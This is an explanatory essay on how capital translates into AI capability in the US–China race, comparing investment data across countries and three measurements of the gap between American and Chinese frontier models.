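# Capital and the US–China AI Race: Investment, Frontier Models and Safety

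## How money becomes AI capability

The competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) is largely between companies. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) in China. These companies build large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and can then write, reason, program computers and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Frontier models are expensive to develop, so a simple prediction is that the country with more capital will lead in frontier AI.

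The record fits the prediction only loosely. American private AI investment in 2025 was 23.1 times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, yet the best American models are only months ahead. Private AI investment is the money that outside investors put into AI companies, much of it venture capital, which buys shares in young, unlisted companies. The figure excludes big companies' own spending and state funds, so the ratio overstates the gap between the two countries' total budgets. But even a much smaller ratio would make a lead of only months puzzling.

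### The chain from capital to capability

Outside investors fund AI development, but much of the money also comes from the profits of hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Tencent. Their capital expenditure (capex) is spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds, which it sets up both to earn returns and to serve industrial policy. Not all of this money goes toward frontier models. Of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025, Stanford HAI assigns $143.2 billion to the category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. The rest went to businesses such as medical software, robots and self-driving cars.

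A developer's greatest need is compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in numbers of equivalent chips. Money can buy compute only if sellers are allowed to supply it, and US export controls limit which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. Chinese developers can get around some of these limits by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

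Staff are easier to find, and their pay differs a lot between the two countries. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High pay helps American companies attract the best people, including many Chinese researchers. It also means that a dollar pays for less research work in San Francisco than in Hangzhou, so the difference in budgets overstates the difference in the number of researchers.

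Developers also pay for data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, both with materials anyone could download. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, however, and they suspect that careful data filtering matters less for big models.

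The largest research bill is for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research and development budgets for compute with the cost of the final training runs, the ones that produced released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, and final runs took 9.6% of it. For the two Chinese companies they used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026:

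| Company | R&D compute spending | Share going to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to guess how busy the chips were and what an hour of chip time cost. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video models. A single one makes up about 40% of the company's total, and leaving them all out lowers the share to about 12%. But at all three companies, most of the money went to work such as running experiments, generating data and training models that were never released.

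Some of that spending is wasted, and some is unavoidable because developers don't know in advance what will work. A rival who learns what works can skip much of it. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its average error is the pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the second stage, which is a serious omission. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares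 two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A better model also doesn't always need a bigger final training run. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion toward about $9 billion.

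Once an AI advance becomes public, it spreads to other companies. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), in late 2024, and several competitors released their own within months. Epoch AI reports that some of these models used several times less training compute. Ideas spread as researchers change employers, gossip and read each other's papers, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps a rival decide what to research.

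Rivals can also copy the finished model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. If the model is closed, a competitor can still collect its answers and use them to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation.

In an essay, Epoch AI suggests that shortcuts can only partly make up for a poorer developer's lack of compute. It considers a company with a tenth of its rival's compute and asks whether each shortcut helps the poorer company more than the richer one. This is the right test, because a shortcut that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged. New ideas don't favour the poorer company, since richer companies can test more of them. Copying works in both directions, and the copier still needs a training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader moves on. Distillation does favour the follower. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that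 it shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is patchy.

In the last step, the model earns money that can help pay for more chips. Companies often quote annual recurring revenue, which is their recent monthly subscription and usage revenue scaled up to a year. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, is a better guide to whether it can fund itself. A company with negative free cash flow needs investors' money for its next round of chips, however fast its sales grow. Its models also lose value quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months (quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*). In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any frontier capability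 to be widely available in less than a year.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this link has a further weakness, because an investor who is also the supplier has little reason to limit spending. A cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, and the inflated spending justifies a higher valuation in the next round. Grogan concludes that heavy spending on pretraining gives no lasting protection from competitors. The argument about incentives is plausible, but the conclusion relies on comparing a reported training cost of under $6 million for a DeepSeek model with American projections in the billions. Denain and Wu's shares show why the cost of one training run is a poor proxy for the cost of developing a model.

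### Diminishing returns to compute

Even if nothing leaked and no money were wasted, a large advantage in money would produce a much smaller advantage in capability, because returns to compute diminish. Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* gives the rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by roughly the same amount.

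An invented example shows what follows. Let every tenfold increase in a developer's compute budget add ten points to its model's score:

| Compute budget (invented) | Score (invented) | Extra cost of the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 120 | |
| $1 billion | 130 | $900 million |
| $10 billion | 140 | $9 billion |

Each ten-point step costs ten times as much as the one before. If one developer has 23 times the budget of another, it is 13.6 points ahead, because the base-10 logarithm of 23 is 1.36. If methods improve and budgets grow on both sides, so that both scores rise by 20 points a year, the poorer developer stays about eight months behind. A 23-to-1 budget ratio can therefore produce a lead of only months, at least if the poorer developer has access to equally good methods.

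How many months a capability gap represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI maintains an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale of general capability. The top score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A seven-point gap therefore meant a lag of fourteen months at the old rate, but means a lag of six months at the new one. The lag in months can shrink even when the gap in capability stays the same.

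Researchers have measured diminishing returns most carefully for pretraining loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula, in which C is compute in FLOP:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot lower the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor. At the paper's prices, $1,000 pays for about 10^20 FLOP, which leaves the loss 0.85 above the floor. Spending $10,000 reduces that gap to 0.59, and spending $100,000 reduces it to 0.42. The first extra $9,000 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.26, and the next $90,000 lowers it by about 0.18.

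This differs slightly from Altman's logarithm, in which each doubling brings the same gain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds a third pattern, in which the accuracy developers can attain on a given test follows an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute, flattening near a ceiling. All three relate gains to the factor by which a developer multiplies its compute.

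Gundlach and colleagues go further and predict convergence. They compare a developer whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that spends a constant $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both. With their preferred numbers, the gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then closes. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the developer with the constant budget gets every algorithmic improvement immediately and for free. Their own evidence is mixed. Cheap models have narrowed the gap with the best ones when the comparison holds the price of use fixed, but a rough comparison by model size suggests that the gap is constant or growing. They also name cases in which their model of convergence may fail, including reinforcement learning and head-to-head contests, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

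Newer data complicate the view that gains keep getting smaller. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to those figures. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

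gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and drew on compute it had not been using. That seems at least as likely as a change in the underlying law. Either way, the figures do not refute diminishing returns, which describe the effect of adding compute while keeping methods the same. Better methods raise the capability a developer gets from any given amount of compute. A rich company can pay for the experiments that find them, and its lead then lasts about as long as it takes rivals to learn of the result, reproduce it and train their own models.

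Companies keep paying for increasingly expensive improvements because they expect each one to be worth more than the last. Altman claims, according to Windows Central, that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He uses that claim to raise money, so it deserves some suspicion, but it is not absurd. A model that can finish a week's work unaided may sell for far more than one that can finish only a day's.

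### Three meanings of "lead"

For a country, leading in AI can mean having the best model, usually judged by test scores. The usual measure of how far a rival is behind is the capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival model that matches it. Test scores are less exact than rankings suggest. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro second with 161.7, each score well within the other's margin of error.

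Scores also mostly cover released models, and developers have better ones in-house. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's next internal model is a further improvement on GPT-6.2 by the company's own loss measure. A developer may hold a model back for commercial reasons or because of its safety framework, which is its published set of rules on the tests and safeguards required before it trains or releases a more capable model.

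Use and revenue are separate measures of who is ahead. In early 2026 OpenAI's estimated annualised revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion, against $53 million for Z.ai. Stanford HAI describes these estimates as directional. Revenue understates the use of open-weight models because people can run a downloaded copy without paying its developer. Several Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, though Epoch AI warns that most Claude users never go through it. Some Chinese developers may be trying to make the best model at a low price rather than the best model overall.

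The remaining meaning is the capacity to build the next model: chips, data centres, staff and the cash to operate them. Capital affects this capacity most directly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Companies can also rent capacity, as Anthropic and Google do with part of SpaceX's data centres.

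A country can be far ahead in computing capacity and only slightly ahead in its best model. Whether that stays true depends partly on how much research AI systems come to do themselves. A company with more compute can set more copies of its best model to work on the next one. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the ratio of compute between the two countries stayed fixed.

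## AI funding in the United States, China, the United Kingdom and India

The 23-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese private AI investment comes from Quid, a data company that tracks investment deals and supplies the figures that Stanford HAI publishes. For the four countries compared here they are:

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
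|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $757.3 billion | 1,953 |
| China | $12.4 billion | $131.8 billion | 161 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $34.1 billion | 172 |
| India | $4.1 billion | $15.4 billion | 108 |

In 2025, American AI companies also raised 48 times as much as British ones and 70 times as much as Indian ones. From 2013 to 2025, however, they raised only 5.7 times as much as Chinese companies. American companies raised 38% of their thirteen-year total in 2025, compared with 9% for Chinese companies.

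American investment rose by 160.2% in 2025, so it must have been about $109.9 billion in 2024. Chinese investment rose by 32.2%, from about $9.4 billion. American investment was therefore about 11.7 times Chinese investment in 2024, and that ratio roughly doubled in 2025 even though Chinese funding also grew.

In 2025, the United States had twelve times as many newly funded AI companies as China and about 1.9 times as much total investment per newly funded company. The 23-to-1 ratio in total investment therefore reflects the number of companies much more than the amount invested per company. Britain had slightly more newly funded companies than China but less than half the total investment.

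The gap is widest in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Quid recorded $163.6 billion in funding for the United States and $1.5 billion for China, or about 110 to 1. Several Chinese companies were releasing strong language models at the time, so $1.5 billion cannot be most of what China spent on them.

### What Quid counts and leaves out

Quid records mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, private investment, and public share offerings, which together came to $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. The country figures cover only private investment, and only in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Quid identifies AI companies by keywords and industry tags and may misclassify some, according to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), which republishes the series.

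Quid found 5,505 private funding rounds in 2025 (a round is when a company raises money from investors), and the amount is undisclosed for 324 of them. Stanford HAI's average of $66.5 million per round equals the total divided by the other 5,181, so the undisclosed rounds add nothing to the total. This probably understates the total only slightly, because companies tend to announce their large rounds.

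The bigger omissions are deliberate. Our World in Data explains that the series excludes listed companies, public money and companies' internal spending. This leaves out Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba and Tencent in China. It also leaves out DeepSeek's early spending. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek ran for three years on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money until 2026.

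These exclusions explain much of the 110-to-1 ratio. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on outside investors, so Quid captures much of their funding. Alibaba and DeepSeek paid for their models themselves, so Quid captures almost none of theirs. The ratio therefore reflects differences in how the two countries finance AI as well as in how much they spend on it.

### Chinese state money

Stanford HAI cites an estimate that China's government guidance funds invested $912 billion in companies across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

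The $184 billion is fifteen times Quid's Chinese figure for 2025, but the two can't simply be added because the $184 billion covers 24 years and stops before the period in which American funding took off. Spread evenly, it comes to $7.7 billion a year. If the funds had invested that much in 2025, China's total would have been about $20.1 billion and the ratio of American to Chinese funding about 14 to 1. State money at that rate would therefore narrow the gap considerably, but most of it would remain. This calculation gives a sense of scale and is not an estimate, since the funds are unlikely to have invested at an even pace.

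Adding the long-run totals is hardly more reliable, because the two periods don't match and the two sources may define an AI company differently. Quid's $131.8 billion plus $184 billion makes $315.8 billion, which would cut the ratio since 2013 from 5.7 to 2.4.

The sum could also count some money twice, because state funds often invest alongside private ones and a database that records the full size of a round includes the state's share. For example, KPMG's survey *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) counts all $7.4 billion of DeepSeek's first outside round as venture capital, but notes that a "significant investment" came from China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

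In March 2025 China announced a state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, with a target of $138 billion over a planned life of 20 years, or about $7 billion a year. The target is larger than all the private AI investment Quid has found in China since 2013, but it covers several industries.

### Two checks on the 23-to-1 ratio

OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 accounts for only part of the increase in the ratio of American to Chinese AI funding, which rose from 11.7 in 2024 to 23 in 2025. If Quid counted the round in full, removing it lowers the American total to $245.9 billion and the ratio to China's $12.4 billion to 19.8. Returning to the 2024 ratio would mean removing about $141 billion. Quid found 28 rounds of more than $1 billion worldwide in 2025, up from 15 the year before, so the increase came from many large deals. Excluding OpenAI's round shows how much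 the ratio depends on one deal, but it gives a less accurate picture of the funding behind frontier models, because OpenAI is one of the main companies developing them.

The other check is to compare spending on data centres, where American companies outspend Chinese ones by only about 6 to 1. This ratio is lower because hyperscalers in both countries pay for much of their data-centre spending out of profits, which Quid doesn't count. The choice of ratio matters even when returns to compute diminish. In the invented example above, a 23-to-1 budget advantage was worth about eight months, while a 6-to-1 advantage is worth 7.8 points, or a little under five months, on the same assumptions.

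The smaller ratio is the better guide for frontier models, since compute is what developers need most. Private investment and capex also overlap. OpenAI uses investors' money to rent data centres that a hyperscaler has built, so adding the two together counts some of the same computing capacity twice.

### Venture capital in 2026

For 2026, KPMG publishes quarterly totals for all four countries, using data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private markets. These totals cover venture capital in every industry, so they also include money for things like batteries, consumer lending and rockets:

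| Country | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $319.2 billion | $268.9 billion | $144.9 billion | $413.8 billion |
| China | $54.1 billion | $22.5 billion | $35.1 billion | $57.6 billion |
| United Kingdom | $25.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $9.4 billion | $19.2 billion |
| India | $14.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $7.6 billion |

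The American total for the first half of the year was already 30% above that for all of 2025, and the Chinese total was 6% above. The American total was 12 times the Chinese total in the first quarter, 4 times in the second, and 7.2 times over the half-year.

Most of that swing comes from a few rounds. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter, and without that round the ratio for the quarter would have been 6.5. In the second quarter, Chinese venture funding reached its highest level in 18 quarters. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion, ByteDance $3 billion, StepFun $2.5 billion and Moonshot $2 billion, together making up 42% of the Chinese total.

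British companies raised about a third as much as Chinese companies in the half-year. Two AI companies, Isomorphic Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, raised about a third of Britain's second-quarter total. In India, consumer companies received a large share of the money, and one of the biggest rounds, $280 million, went to the digital lender KreditBee.

AI companies raised $355.9 billion, or 86%, of American venture funding in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). The Chinese figure is less exact. TMTPost's *2026中美创投*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the 30 best-funded Chinese AI companies raised about 170 billion yuan in the same months, more than half of all Chinese AI funding. The total was therefore between 170 and 340 billion yuan, or roughly $25 billion to $50 billion. These figures imply that American AI companies raised about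 7 to 14 times as much venture funding as Chinese ones.

This is well below Quid's ratio for 2025, and some of the fall is probably real, since Chinese developers raised far more in 2026 than before. But the American and Chinese figures come from different data companies, which may define AI differently. Chinese funding also kept growing after June. DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to TMTPost. That is more than Quid's total for all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

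In the United States, five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 73% of the country's venture funding, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, identifies them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and the data company Databricks. By comparison, the average deal worldwide that quarter was $66.3 million and the median was $4.0 million, according to CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1 2026* (2026).

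AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026) lists KPMG's figures for the largest first-quarter rounds: $122 billion for OpenAI, $30.6 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI and $16 billion for Waymo. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI thus raised $237.6 billion in six months, two thirds of all American AI venture funding. These three companies account for most of the gap between the two countries, since excluding them while keeping every Chinese round lowers the US–China ratio for all venture capital from 7.2 to about 3.

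Those three build frontier models, however, so they are better compared with Chinese companies that do the same. DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot raised $11.9 billion in the second quarter, and CB Insights reports another $1.4 billion for StepFun and Moonshot in the first. The three American developers raised about 18 times as much as these three. This comparison is also incomplete, because it leaves out MiniMax and Z.ai, which raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January, and Alibaba, which pays for its models itself.

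American funding spread out somewhat in the third quarter. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) puts American venture capital at $515.8 billion through September, with 82.7% going to AI. Subtracting the first half leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which AI took about $71 billion, or 69%. No round was on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but companies worldwide closed a record 27 rounds of at least $1 billion, according to Huxiu.

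Some of this money comes from companies that sell chips and computing to AI developers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, Huxiu reports. Huxiu also puts corporate investors' share of American AI venture funding at 87.9%. According to KPMG, the usual statistic counts the full value of every round in which a corporate investor took part, however small its contribution, so the amount that corporations themselves supplied is unknown. To the extent that developers spend such investments on the investor's own products, the American totals overstate how much new capital is entering the industry.

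Venture totals also exclude money that companies raise by listing on a stock exchange. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, raised $85.7 billion in June 2026. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November, according to TMTPost. Together, the two listings brought in more than three times the total of Chinese venture funding in the first half of the year, though SpaceX will spend some of its money on rockets.

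### Why the totals disagree

Data companies' estimates of AI funding in the first quarter of 2026 differ. PitchBook's figures put US funding at 12 times China's. Crunchbase's data, reprinted by CryptoRank (2026), show $247 billion for the United States and $16.1 billion for China, a ratio of 15. CB Insights reports $236.1 billion for the United States. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) uses $267 billion for the United States and $20 billion for China, a ratio of 13.

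Funding totals differ partly because data companies count the same deal differently. CB Insights puts xAI's first-quarter round at $7.5 billion, and KPMG puts it at $20 billion. CB Insights counts only equity, which is money paid for shares, so the rest may have been debt. The companies also revise their figures as they learn of more deals. KPMG first put the worldwide total for the quarter at $330.9 billion, then raised it to $332.9 billion three months later.

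Because these differences add up, totals for worldwide venture funding through September vary by source. Crunchbase counted $679 billion, and Dominguez's newsletter reported $698 billion. Adding KPMG's earlier half-year figure to the $170.9 billion given for the third quarter in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) produces a KPMG total of about $731 billion.

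Disagreement about what counts as AI has a much larger effect. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at a little over a quarter of the world's venture funding in 2025. NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture capital firms, puts it at 65.4% of American venture funding, or about $209 billion. That American funding alone would be about 41% of KPMG's total for worldwide venture funding that year, so Bain must be using a narrower definition.

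NVCA's figures also cast some doubt on the doubling of the US–China ratio. They imply about $108 billion of American AI funding in 2024, close to Quid's $110 billion, but for 2025 Quid's figure is $77 billion higher than NVCA's. Part of that difference may arise because Quid includes private equity, which buys stakes in more mature companies. With NVCA's American figure and Quid's Chinese one, the ratio would have risen from about 11.5 to 17 instead of 23. The gap still widened sharply in 2025, but the size of the increase depends on which deals are counted as AI investment.

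According to Yap, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that American AI companies raised more than $380 billion in venture capital between 2023 and 2026, and that Chinese start-ups raised barely a tenth as much. A ratio of about 10 to 1 is plausible for a period that includes the years before the American surge, but the American total seems low compared with the other sources. Quid's American figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $396 billion, and NVCA's figure for 2025 and PitchBook's for the first half of 2026 add up to $565 billion. The difference would make sense if BCG used a narrower definition of an AI company or stopped counting early in 2026. Yap, an executive at the financing firm EquitiesFirst, cites BCG's estimate to argue that Chinese founders need new sources of money.

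Quid may also miss many Chinese deals. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts AI venture capital from about 2012 to 2024 at $598 billion for the United States, $276 billion for China and $39 billion for the United Kingdom. Quid's totals for 2013 to 2024 are $471 billion, $119 billion and $28 billion. MUFG's total is 27% higher than Quid's for the United States but more than twice as high for China. The long-run ratio of American to Chinese funding is therefore 2.2 to 1 in MUFG's series and 3.9 to 1 in Quid's. If Quid undercounted both countries by the same proportions in 2025, the ratio for that year would be about 13 to 1.

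## Three measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

The lead that American investment has produced is as hard to measure as the investment itself. In spring 2026, Stanford HAI put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the US government put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the percentage is based on votes for preferred models, while the other two estimate how far Chinese models lag in capability.

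### The 2.7% gap in Arena scores

Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A formula borrowed from chess ratings turns the votes into scores. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was the best Chinese model with 1,464, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The published gap of 2.7% evidently comes from dividing the 39-point difference by the Chinese score, since dividing by the American score gives 2.6%.

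Neither percentage means much, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction about which answer voters will prefer, and the gap would fall to 1.6%. Only differences between scores carry information. Leaving ties aside, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of the votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model in 55.6% of comparisons. That is a small lead, but dividing the point gap by a model's score would make almost any lead look small. A model 400 points ahead would win ten of every eleven votes, yet by that calculation it would be only 27% better.

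The Next Web also compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those older gaps are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly, so they are not in the same unit as the 2.7%. The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023, but not by the factor of ten that the comparison suggests.

The Arena result shows that people asking their own questions rate the two models almost equally. Many of those questions are too easy to separate strong models, and voters may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer. American and Chinese models have swapped first place on such rankings several times since early 2025, but an American model has been first throughout that period on Epoch AI's index, which uses scores on tests with right answers.

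### Seven months on Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI uses scores on its Capabilities Index to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For every day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The fourteen-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

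A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly, so a single reading depends heavily on its date. The average is steadier, but it covers data only up to about the end of 2025, so it excludes 2026 models.

Epoch AI also found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, regardless of country. Press reports have sometimes given this figure as China's lag. The comparison of open and closed models overlaps with that of Chinese and American models because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed. There are exceptions in both countries, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight.

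The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The open-model lag is therefore closer to the seven-month Chinese lag than it appears from the headline figures.

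### Eight months in the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sit different questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

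pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A given advantage in ability therefore multiplies a model's odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds.

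On this scale V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5. GPT-5.5 therefore has 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance of solving it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The advantage matters most on tasks that V4 usually fails. Nobody would notice it on tasks that both models nearly always get right, which helps explain why Arena shows a near tie despite such a large lead.

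CAISI converted the gap from points to months by comparing each country's best models over time. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, however, V4 was level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results, and included two tests whose questions are not public. On one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, though a few outside parties may have seen its questions. CAISI's results were:

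| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Difficult science problems | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | Mathematics | 96–100% | 96–97% |

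V4 came close on well-known public tests but fell far behind on the private ones, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned the model to the public tests. The gap doesn't prove this, because the private tests also demand different skills, and V4's worst result came on hacking challenges from a platform outside CAISI. An error in running the model is a less likely explanation, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result.

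CAISI had seen a similar pattern in late 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model answered 84% of GPQA's science questions correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-5, but solved only 40% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

A single ability score does not show these differences between subjects. Live in the Future, a website, suggests that the lag might be weeks in mathematics and more than a year in hacking. It also notes that CAISI's tests did not cover images, languages other than English or long documents, although V4 can take in a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at once.

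The objection about mathematics is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored 90% to 93% on the same three contests. Nearly every recent model passes these tests, so close scores on them are poor evidence that the gap is small.

The weighting is more questionable. CAISI weights its five subjects equally, but V4 took only one hacking test and one abstract reasoning test, so those two of its nine tests carry two fifths of the weight. Those two and PortBench are the tests where V4 did worst, and together they carry half the weight. CAISI also had to estimate the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Another equally reasonable set of weights could shorten the lag.

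CAISI also has an interest in the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Still, choosing the tests in advance limits the room for bias, and CAISI did report results that favoured DeepSeek. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

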